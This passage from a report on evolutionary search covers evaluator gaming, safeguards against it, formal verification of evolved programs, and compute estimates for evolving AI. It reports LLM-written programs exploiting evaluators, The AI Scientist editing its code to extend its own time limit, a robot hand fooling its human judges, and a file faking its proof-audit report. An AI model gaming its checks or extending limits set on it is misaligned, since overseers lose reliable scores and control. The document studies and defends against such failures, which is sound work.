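Simple mathematics can rule out some false scores. The total area of circles that don't overlap can't exceed the area of the square, and for a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. For 26 circles, the sum therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. In runs that had no other check, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3. But this rule would miss a program that scored 2.64 with very slightly overlapping circles.

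Vesper can also use a second agent, which reads each program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that this agent rejects can't become parents. The table gives averages over two runs with the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and the same token budget.

| Could agents read records of earlier attempts? | Second agent | Programs produced | Rejected | Best valid score |
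|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| No | No | 452 | not checked | 2.63599 |
| Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Yes | No | 742 | not checked | 2.63599 |

The second agent kept suspect programs out of the population, but inspection used tokens, so each run produced about a quarter fewer programs. Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection improved the stronger model's results. Their figures don't support this, since the best valid score from the two runs was the same or lower with the second agent. Two runs are too few to rule out a benefit. People would also find it harder to remove false scores afterwards on a problem without an obvious upper limit.

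Another approach is to prevent candidate programs from changing the important parts of the test. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) evolved code for training a small language model as quickly as possible. The model had to reach a set loss, a measure of error, on text it had not seen. If a program could rewrite the loss formula, it could report success without training anything. The evaluator therefore inserted its own loss formula and data just before each run, overwriting any changes. It also blocked changes to the masks that control which parts of a text the model can see.

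The best evolved program took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the existing record. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard also excludes legitimate improvements to how the loss is calculated. They don't report how many gaming attempts it stopped.

The safeguard also left a flaw in the score. During the search, the software ranked programs by multiplying the time per training step by the final loss, so a program that doubled the loss but cut the time by more than half would rank higher, even though it failed the task. The researchers therefore accepted a program as a result only if it met the required loss.

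### How common is it?

Collections of anecdotes show that gaming takes many forms and has occurred for decades, but not how often it happens. For their 2018 collection, Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. Both groups looked for surprises, and neither counted the runs in which nothing odd happened.

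The few available counts measure different things. In the program-repair study, 409 of 414 accepted patches were wrong, but they came from one system with unusually poor tests. Poudel and colleagues found gaming in two of four runs, and later in a longer run. Oved and colleagues also had to remove programs that exploited the evaluators.

Vesper gives a rejection rate for individual programs, but only on one task. The second agent rejected between 8 and 17 per cent of the stronger model's programs and none of the roughly 375 that a weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote under inspection. The second agent also used GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so it may have missed that model's tricks. However, in the runs without inspection, only the stronger model's programs produced impossible scores.

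Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models game evaluators more often. That is plausible, because a better programmer can find faults that a worse one would miss. But comparing two models on one problem is weak evidence for a general trend. The rates also depend on the second agent's judgement, and the researchers don't say how often it was wrong.

### The same failures without evolution

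Reinforcement learning produces the same kinds of failure. In one case, researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's points as the reward. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

Programs can fool human judges too. In another experiment, people watched video clips of a robot hand and chose the clips in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

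Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning have produced some nearly identical failures. An evolutionary search found a way for a six-legged robot to move upside down without using its feet. Later, a simulated humanoid trained with reinforcement learning learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

A more powerful search can also find gaps in an evaluation that weaker searches missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, using rewards based partly on a language model's judgement of progress. The agent was scored as succeeding in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than the researchers expected, because it used a trick that earlier methods had not found. It stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters appear to change into other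 characters. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the evaluator recorded a success.

Language models can interfere with the limits people set on them even when no population is evolving. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, uses language models to write and run machine-learning experiments. Its developers set a two-hour limit on running code. When one experiment took too long, the system edited the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster.

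Researchers trained a controller to keep the plasma in a fusion reactor stable, but it violated a constraint that nobody had written down. It kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put so much strain on the machine that the physicists asked the researchers not to use the controller again. The researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils, and the new version kept the plasma stable without the strain.

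Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking does not depend on a particular training method. Their examples support this, but can't show whether evolution leads to reward hacking more or less often than other methods.

How a candidate can cheat also depends on what it can change. A boat-racing agent can only steer, and a tree of arithmetic operations can only calculate a number, so either can exploit a badly designed score but neither can rewrite the evaluator. A program in an ordinary programming language may be able to, unless people run it where it can't reach the evaluator's code, memory or stored answers.

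## How can people steer, understand and check what evolves?

Keeping the evaluator out of a program's reach stops the program from tampering with its score, but doesn't make it do what people want. People can also restrict what the search can build, study how the winning program works, and check it before using it. All of this takes effort, and restrictions can stop a search from finding its best answers.

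### Making unwanted programs impossible

In ordinary genetic programming any branch can replace any other, so the software can build expressions such as 3+(x<2), which adds a number to a yes-or-no answer. David Montana's *Strongly Typed Genetic Programming* (1995) prevents this by giving every part of an expression a type. Addition takes two numbers and returns a number, while a comparison takes two numbers and returns yes or no. Mutation and crossover can put a branch only where its type fits.

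Types rule out a larger share of programs as the programs grow. Suppose the task calls for a yes-or-no answer, and programs may use addition, multiplication and "less than", with numbers at the tips of the tree. "Less than" must then appear at the top of the tree and nowhere else. This rule allows 22 per cent of trees with two operations but fewer than 1 per cent of trees with ten, and the software never has to score the trees that break it.

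A grammar can restrict programs further, because its rules cover the layout of the whole program. People evolving a boiler controller could require every candidate to have the form "if the water is above 95 degrees, cut the fuel; otherwise, set the fuel by this formula", and let only the formula evolve. No candidate could then lose the temperature check. Another reason to restrict programs, given by Janikow (1996) in *A methodology for processing problem constraints in genetic programming*, is that many searches may explore redundant or invalid solutions.

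People have to write these rules, and a rule can exclude useful programs as well as nonsensical ones. Some programming languages treat "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so (x<1)+(x<2)+(x<3) counts how many of the three limits x is below. A typed search can't build this expression unless people supply a way to convert yes/no answers into numbers. Types and grammars also control a program's form more than its behaviour. The boiler controller will always cut the fuel above 95 degrees, but its formula may still heat the water too fast.

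### Hard limits and penalties

People often can't tell from a program's form whether it will obey a limit on its behaviour. They can have the evaluator reject any candidate that breaks the limit, or keep it and penalise its score.

As with the overloaded delivery van, a candidate can gain by breaking a limit if the penalty is too low, and it can be hard to know beforehand how high to set it. Suppose a spacecraft is 12 metres from its dock and must not exceed 20 centimetres per second. Its score is the docking time in seconds plus W points for each centimetre per second over the limit, and lower is better. A craft that travels at the limit scores 60. If W is 1, a craft that travels at 35 centimetres per second takes about 34 seconds and gets a 15-point penalty, so it scores better, at about 49.

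In this example W has to be about 3 or more, because near the limit each extra centimetre per second saves almost 3 seconds. To choose W, people need to know how much time speeding saves, and they may not know that when they start the search.

Rejecting every candidate that breaks the limit avoids having to choose W. But if nearly all the early candidates break it, the software has almost nothing to breed from. A compromise is to reserve some places in the population for candidates that obey the limit.

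In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) tested this compromise on simulated spacecraft docking. Each candidate paired a controller with a certificate, a formula that software could use to prove that the craft would obey a speed limit and dock within a certain time. The team ranked candidates by their simulated performance and ran the search 20 times with half the survivors' places reserved for certified candidates, then 20 times without the reservation.

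With the reservation, 515 of the 10,120 new candidates had valid certificates. Without it, none did. The starting populations contained 144 certified candidates, but all of them had disappeared after the first generation.

The team also tried certifying the controllers from the unreserved search afterwards. Of the 9,399 that passed a basic numerical test, it found new certificates for two. The others may still have been safe, since they might have had certificates of a kind the team did not try. But people who need a guarantee can't count on adding it after the search has finished. The experiment evolved only the numbers in fixed formulas, so it is less clear how well the same rule would work for evolving code.

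### Several aims at once

People who don't want to decide how much each aim counts can keep the aims separate. In multi-objective evolution, the software scores every candidate on each aim and favours those that no other candidate beats. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one.

Suppose controller A docks in 60 seconds and uses 5 kilograms of fuel, B takes 45 seconds and 8 kilograms, and C takes 62 seconds and 6 kilograms. A beats C on both time and fuel. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, so both survive, and people can choose between them after the run, when they know that docking 15 seconds sooner takes 3 more kilograms of fuel.

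Keeping aims separate works less well as the number of aims grows. If scores on different aims were unrelated, about 7 of 1,000 random candidates would be unbeaten with two aims, about 157 with five and about 765 with ten. With ten aims, selection would hardly favour any candidate over the rest. Keeping aims separate also doesn't enforce limits, because the fastest controller is unbeaten however badly it breaks the speed limit.

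### People as the judges

Some aims are hard to express as a formula. Someone with a hearing aid can tell which of two adjustments sounds better without being able to write a rule for it. In interactive evolution, a person judges the candidates in place of a fitness function. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method, with uses including hearing aids, music, industrial design and computer graphics.

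The main difficulty is that people get tired. Takagi reports that 10 or 20 generations are usually the maximum. The population is also small, because all the images have to fit on a screen, or because the person has to remember sounds that play one after another.

One art program in the survey shows 20 images in each generation. Someone who picks one favourite per generation for 20 generations sees 400 images, but these choices convey at most 86 bits of information, compared with about 10,000 for the long automatic search described earlier.

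A few dozen bits can still be useful if the search starts with suitable ingredients. In another experiment in the survey, people adjusted three lights to give a computer-generated figure a particular look. Interactive evolution helped people with little or no lighting experience, but it did not significantly help experienced designers, who already knew what they wanted and how to get it.

According to Pei and Takagi (2024), in *Research progress survey on interactive evolutionary computation*, almost all work in the field that isn't about applications aims to reduce the burden on users. For example, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues asked the user to pick a favourite from a small part of a large population, and only once every few generations. This cut the number of human evaluations tenfold compared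 with a standard method.

People could also train a model of their preferences and use it to judge most of the candidates. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman suggest this in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) because a large search can require more human judgement than is practical. However, a search can find candidates that fool the model, as happened with the classifier in Rainbow Teaming.

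### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues focus mainly on open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new things instead of reaching one goal. They argue that this involves a tension between creativity and control. The designers choose incentives and an environment, much as a regulator does for an economy, and can't easily predict what will come out.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between freedom and control with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. Central control would probably slow progress a great deal, but complete freedom might spread knowledge of how to build weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement.

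A fixed target can prevent evolution from finding a solution. Suppose a robot stands one metre from its goal with a wall in between, and the only way round starts with five metres in the opposite direction. If the fitness function measures closeness to the goal, a robot that starts along the correct route scores worse than one that stays at the wall. Selection therefore fills the population with robots that stay at the wall.

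Novelty search avoids this trap by ignoring the goal and scoring each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates. Once many robots have visited the area near the wall, a robot has to go somewhere else to score well. Some go further away, and eventually one may find a way round the wall.

People still influence novelty search by deciding what counts as different. If they record only where a robot finishes on a 10×10 grid, there are 100 possible behaviours, and the search can soon cover most of them. If they record the robot's square at five different moments, there are up to ten billion, and the search may use all its computing time finding new ways to wander around. Novelty search also does nothing by default to avoid dangerous behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test in which it must find as many behaviours as possible without trying any that crash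 into a wall.

The examples from biology don't settle how far people can control an open-ended process. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads did great damage in Australia without solving the problem they were brought in to fix. People chose which foxes bred in each generation, while the toads reproduced without supervision.

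*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance may stop working as a system changes, so people would have to keep updating the guidance. This is much less of a problem for an ordinary search with a fixed fitness function and a final test, because people can stop the search and keep one version.

Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether departing from the designers' incentives is always a failure. They argue that much of what people value, such as art and justice, would disappear if everyone just maximised reproduction. This is a fair point about human history, but it doesn't show designers how to get only the departures they would welcome.

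### Code that does nothing

To understand an evolved program, people first have to find the parts that affect its result, because evolved programs tend to fill up with code that doesn't. Specialists call this extra code bloat.

One reason is that idle code can protect a program's offspring. Suppose a program has 20 statements, all essential, and a mutation changes one at random. Every child is likely to be worse. If the program gains 40 idle statements, two thirds of its children will work as well as the parent. Programs with idle code therefore leave more working descendants, even though the code doesn't raise their scores. Idle code also slows improvement, because most mutations no longer affect what the program does.

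*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured bloat in a search at Google for better ways to train neural networks. Towards the end of five runs of 300,000 programs each, about 70 per cent of program statements had no effect.

The team had allowed unused statements on purpose. Each mutation changed only one statement, so a new calculation often had to remain unused until another mutation connected it to the output. A penalty for length, like the one Fogel's team used, discourages bloat but can also remove these half-finished improvements.

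Software can often find idle statements in source code by working backwards from the output and marking everything that feeds into it. Chen and colleagues used this kind of analysis to cut their programs to about a third of their length. It works because one statement can affect another only in ways that the programming language defines, a restriction that physical hardware doesn't have.

### Thompson's circuit

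In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The chip had 64×64 cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used one 10×10 corner, where a string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and how it was connected.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the task in detail. The circuit had to tell apart two electrical tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, keeping its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided none and allowed no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones by itself, and many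 people thought the task was impossible.

The population contained 50 circuits. To score each one, the software loaded it onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score depended on how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. In earlier experiments, the score had depended only on whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, and evolution had failed because small improvements didn't raise the score.

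The best circuit in the first population produced five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. The circuit nearly worked at 2,800 generations and had no visible faults by about 4,100. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced the connections back from the output, which ruled out about half of the 100. He had software hold individual cells at a constant value and check whether the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that mattered.

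The wiring diagram showed no path from some of these 32 to the output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, and holding others constant caused smaller faults. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, but he did not establish which.

The circuit worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, centred on about 31°C. Its output became unsteady for the higher tone when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, and for the lower tone when he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows.

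He also suspected that the circuit might fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips are exactly alike. For this paper, however, he tested it only on a different region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in that region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

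Thompson planned to make later circuits more reliable by testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. Such tests could steer evolution away from designs that depend on one chip, but they would not explain how the winning design works. People can also use a circuit they don't understand by adding a simpler one that detects its errors and resets it, provided the errors are easy to detect.

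Thompson attributed the circuit's small size to evolution's freedom to use any physical effect that raised the score. The same freedom made the circuit hard to understand, because evolution did not have to divide it into parts and limit how they interact, as human designers do so that they can analyse each part separately.

### The Lion optimizer

Chen and colleagues also got a tangled result, but they could simplify it. They were looking for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. Their search started from AdamW, a widely used optimizer, and could combine 45 mathematical functions.

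After software had removed the idle statements from one of the best programs, 12 were left. The researchers reduced these to six:

- They deleted a hyperbolic cosine because the program always overwrote the answer before using it.
- They deleted two statements that altered the gradient, after finding that the program worked equally well without them.
- Three statements squared a number m, took the square root and divided m by the result. Since m/√(m²) is 1 for any positive number and −1 for any negative one, a single "sign" function could replace all three.
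- Two running averages, with multipliers of about 0.9 and 1.1, had the same effect as one with a multiplier of 0.99.

The resulting optimizer, called Lion, is easy to describe. It blends the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones. It then moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the blend, and shrinks all the weights slightly.

People can work out some of Lion's properties from this description. It needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two. One image model could be trained on eight chips with Lion, while AdamW needed at least 16. Lion's updates also tend to be larger, so users have to choose a smaller step size.

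It is harder to explain why Lion often trains better networks. Chen and colleagues suggest that making all the steps the same size adds noise, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. In one comparison, a network trained with Lion made more errors on its training images than one trained with AdamW, but was 2 per cent more accurate on new images. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. On some large datasets, Lion had no clear advantage. So people can understand every line of a program without knowing how well it will perform.

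### What different checks guarantee

The available checks differ greatly in strength. The table ranks them by what people can conclude when a program passes.

| Check | What passing establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check of a mathematical identity | The result is right for every input | Whether people needed that identity |
| Formal proof of a stated property | The property holds in every case the statement covers | Whether the statement and its assumptions are right |
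| Tests on fresh cases | Failures are probably rare on similar cases | Rare failures and different conditions |
| Human review | A reviewer found nothing wrong | Anything the reviewer missed |

Software can check some evolved results exactly, such as AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices. Each of the 16 numbers in the answer depends on products of the 16 numbers in one matrix and the 16 in the other. The software expands the method's formulas and checks that all 16×16×16 = 4,096 coefficients are right. If they are, the method works for every pair of 4×4 matrices, and people can confirm this without knowing how evolution found it.

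Few practical programs reduce to a single identity, so people usually rely on tests. Testing a program on fresh cases can put a likely upper limit on its failure rate, but only for cases like those in the test. This mattered for Lion because the tasks used in the search took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while real uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. In many runs, scores on the small tasks kept rising after performance on larger ones had started to fall, and in half of 50 runs this happened early. The developers therefore tested promising programs on tasks ten times larger, and those that did well moved on to tasks 100 times larger.

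Fresh cases also become less informative when people use them to choose a winner. Suppose 100 programs are each right 90 per cent of the time, and people test them all on the same 100 cases. The best score will be about 97 per cent through luck alone. To measure the winner's true accuracy, people need to test it on another set of cases that they didn't use to choose it.

Human review comes last in the table because it gives no measurable guarantee, but it can reveal problems that automatic checks miss. When Thompson was working out which cells his circuit needed, the automatic test missed very small losses in performance that added up. He had to watch the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch occasional faults. A reviewer can also ask whether the test or theorem was the right one, which can't be established by proving the theorem.

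### Combining evolution with formal proof

In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers put formal verification inside the evolutionary loop. Jain and colleagues checked docking certificates in exact arithmetic during the search. They then produced proofs in Lean for the best run of each method. Lean is a language with a small program, called the kernel, that checks every step of a proof.

These proofs cover far more situations than a simulation can. In another problem, a spacecraft pursues a moving target, and the theorem holds for every manoeuvre the target can make within its thrust limit. But the researchers say that "the kernel cannot check intent", so people still have to decide whether the theorem describes the right property and a realistic spacecraft.

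The original proofs used a simplified model of the spacecraft that ignored how far a thruster moves the craft within each one-second step. When the team included this movement, all 24 designs it rechecked still had valid certificates. But for the six best pursuit designs, the guaranteed capture distance became 2.9 to 4.7 times as large, and these designs lost their lead over the others.

The software around a proof checker can also fail. An early version of the team's audit accepted a supposed proof of a false statement because a file could print a fake report about its own assumptions. The team then had a separate program inspect the assumptions directly.

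*AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) evolved ordinary code instead of numbers in a fixed formula. Each candidate was a C program with a formal specification of what it should do. It earned one point for passing a basic check of the code and specification, and another if automatic provers could show that the program met the specification. In the best case, AutoICE produced a verified program for 90.36 per cent of the tasks, compared with 85.36 per cent for the leading alternative.

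How much evolution helped depended on the language model. On 12 tasks with short descriptions, the researchers compared evolution with repeatedly asking a model to correct a single program. Evolution raised the average success rate from 65 to 88.33 per cent with DeepSeek-R1, but only from 81.67 to 83.33 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The language model wrote both the program and the specification, so a proof shows only that the two agree. A wrong program can satisfy an incomplete specification, just as it can pass Holland's simple check on sorting programs.

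*FormalEvolve* (2026) addresses this difficulty for mathematics. It evolves Lean versions of claims written in ordinary language, and checks separately whether each version is valid Lean and whether it has the intended meaning. The check on meaning can't be a formal proof, because the original claim is in ordinary language.

A strict checker can also leave evolution with no improvements to select. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports trying to improve a proved bound on a mathematical constant with ShinkaEvolve. Of 103 programs, 88 only proved the existing bound again and 15 failed. The language model made cosmetic edits and didn't try to change the proof's structure. No candidate scored higher than the starting program, so selection could not guide the search towards a better bound. This was a single run, and the model could not use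 tools, so it doesn't show that evolution is generally bad at proofs.

### Where source code has the advantage

People have more ways to control evolved source code than evolved networks or circuits. They can restrict it with types and grammars, automatically remove statements that have no effect, and edit one line without retraining anything. They can also prove that a program has a property, at least when the program is short and the property is easy to state.

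These methods are much less useful for a neural network, whether evolution or gradient descent set its weights. Nearly every weight may affect the output a little, so tracing connections removes few of them. No single weight corresponds to a rule people could read or correct. Jain and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes verify a trained neural controller, but such a proof doesn't make the controller readable. If evolution also invents the network's architecture, existing tools for studying networks may not fit it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this problem to neuroscience, which has not yet worked out how the brain operates.

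Evolved hardware is even harder to analyse if people let it use any physical effect. Even a complete wiring diagram can leave out the interactions that make the circuit work, and people could then learn little about the chip from a proof about the diagram. They can avoid this by evolving the circuit in a simulation that allows only standard digital behaviour, but the circuit then can't use the effects that made Thompson's so small.

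The advantages of source code don't extend to everything a program produces. People can read and explain the six statements in Lion, but the networks developers train with it still have millions or billions of weights that nobody can read in the same way.

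## Could evolution produce advanced AI, and at what cost?

Lion is a small piece of evolved code in a training process that relies mostly on gradient descent. Evolving a complete AI system would be far more ambitious. The main reason to think it is possible is that biological evolution produced human intelligence.

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI of at least that level before long, by which he means within centuries, provided that no disaster or deliberate decision stops the work. People should get there much faster than evolution did because they have foresight, which evolution lacked. He adds that evolved AI would probably not stop at the human level, because people could then improve the evolutionary algorithm or run it for longer.

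He acknowledged that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to duplicate.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that intelligence is not extremely hard to produce, so engineers will probably manage it by some method. In the second, engineers run evolutionary algorithms on computers fast enough to repeat what evolution did. Only the second concerns evolutionary programming, and it works only if people have enough computing power.

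### Did evolution need extraordinary luck?

Both versions assume that it did not. Shulman and Bostrom explain why our own existence is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who asks the question will find that it evolved on their own planet, because the other planets have nobody to ask. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

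If intelligence were that rare, a faithful rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail. People would have to simulate vast numbers of planets to get one success.

How much we can infer from our existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind. If that kind is "evolved intelligent beings", all of them will find that intelligence evolved, whether it is common or rare, so our existence doesn't favour either view. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then consider common intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as rare intelligence.

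That would settle the matter, but Shulman and Bostrom recognise that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The same assumption has other strange results. For example, anyone who thought there was even a tiny chance that the world contained infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that it did.

They therefore also look for evidence that the selection effect can't explain. Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own line of descent, but not necessarily in others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive intelligence separately from humans. So learning and tool use are unlikely to be the steps that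 required extraordinary luck.

The evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once and might have been very hard to evolve. No other living species has reached the human level, and a brain that works like an octopus's may not be able to. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, intelligence could still be exceptionally hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many ways it could be hard, which should make people somewhat more confident that AI is feasible.

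### How much computation would it take to rerun evolution?

The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which tried to predict when AI would transform society. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, her framework treats computation as a key bottleneck. One of its reference points, the "evolution anchor", is the total computation that nervous systems performed from the first neurons to the first humans.

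According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, with brains like those of nematode worms on average. If each brain performs about 10⁴ operations a second, together they perform 10²⁵ a second. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, to the nearest power of ten, so the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron takes from about one operation a second, in a very abstract model, to about 10¹⁰ in a very detailed one. Simulating all of them for a billion years would take between 3×10⁴¹ and 3×10⁵¹ operations. Cotra's figure is close to the low end of this range. (The range they published starts a thousand times lower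 than these inputs imply.)

The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Cotra's figure for rerunning evolution is 200 trillion times as large. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them, but even if one were 100 times the size of Grok 4's, Cotra's figure would still be two trillion times as large. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic in 2020, rerunning evolution would cost about ten billion times the world's annual economic output.

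Epoch AI also reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in about 20 years, but companies achieved much of this growth by spending more, and they can't keep multiplying their budgets for that long. Still, progress has been faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that she had underestimated the growth of "effective compute", a measure that also counts better algorithms.

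Cotra treated 10⁴¹ as an upper bound and thought the true requirement was probably many orders of magnitude lower. Evolution selected for much besides intelligence, as in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and use tests that become gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom say these improvements might cut the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting five would leave a search two billion times as large as Grok 4's training run, while cutting 15 would make it smaller than that run. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show whether an efficient version is feasible.

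The computation required could also be higher than Cotra estimates. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objects that her calculation includes the animals' neurons but omits the complex environment they lived in. He thinks the error could be many orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this problem, and argue that a simple environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how simple the environment could be. Cotra's figure is an upper bound only if the environment takes little computation to simulate and the evolution of intelligence on Earth was not exceptionally lucky.

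Cotra did not expect developers to rerun evolution. CeSIA reports that she gave 65 per cent of the weight in her forecast to estimates based on training neural networks. Their middle values ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations using 2020 methods, all well below the evolutionary figure.

### Why programmers did not evolve large programs from scratch

Computation had also limited more modest attempts. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the field and observed that nobody was evolving nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention. He considered several explanations and concluded that existing methods needed too much computation to do it. This fits the limits on selection and random edits described earlier.

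Programmers have since avoided this obstacle by no longer evolving software from scratch. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, people supply the initial program and a language model writes the changes. These systems don't refute Yampolskiy's observation, which was about software evolved from scratch.

The new method still depends on a great deal of computation, which developers use beforehand to train the language model with gradient descent. They can then use the model in any number of searches.

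### How an evolution strategy estimates a gradient

An evolution strategy scores randomly altered copies of a network and uses the scores to estimate which direction to move each weight. For a large network, this usually takes much more computation than gradient descent, which computes the directions instead of estimating them.

The version that researchers now use on language models starts with one set of weights, θ, and makes N altered copies. Each copy adds random noise to every weight. If εᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy i, σ is the size of the noise, and f is the fitness function, the estimate of the gradient is

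g ≈ (1/Nσ) × the sum of f(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ over all N copies.

The software then moves the weights a small distance in the direction of g. Noise that led to high scores has more influence on g, so the weights move towards the better copies and away from the worse ones.

With a single weight, this works very well. In the gradient-descent example at the start of the report, the error was ⅔(w−1)², and its slope at w = 0 was −4/3. An evolution strategy could instead test w = 0.1 and w = −0.1, where the errors are 0.540 and 0.807. With σ = 0.1 and random numbers of 1 and −1, the strategy's formula gives −1.33, the correct slope. Two trials are enough, and the software does not need the formula for the error.

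In a large network, each trial changes every weight at once and returns one score. Because that score combines the effects of billions of changes, it is very hard to tell what any one of them did. If the score changes in proportion to small changes in the weights, the gradient estimated from the trials is typically about 45 degrees from the true gradient when there are as many trials as weights. With 30 trials and seven billion weights, the angle is 89.996 degrees, so the estimate is almost entirely noise. Gradient descent computes the exact gradient of the error on the same examples with roughly three times the work of running the network once.

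In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that, if the noise is small enough, the average update of an evolution strategy approaches the ordinary gradient as networks grow. When a gradient is available, such a strategy is therefore a noisy form of gradient descent.

But evolution strategies have practical advantages. They work even when the score has no gradient, as when a language model earns a point only for a correct final answer. They also need less memory, because the software doesn't have to store the intermediate results needed to compute a gradient. And the work is easy to divide among computers. Each computer can recreate the others' noise from a short random seed, so they only have to exchange scores instead of billions of numbers.

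### Training language models with evolution strategies

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train networks to control simulated robots and play video games. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as comparable to those of reinforcement learning, although evolution needed more trials. For years afterwards, researchers applied such methods only to networks with up to a few million weights, because they assumed searching billions would be hopeless.

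Qiu and colleagues tested that assumption by fine-tuning language models, which means training existing models further. They adjusted every weight in models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, using only 30 altered copies at each step. In the task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100×(6+3)+50.

The researchers compared evolution with two standard forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to the same question, and gradient descent makes the better answers more likely. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

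| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
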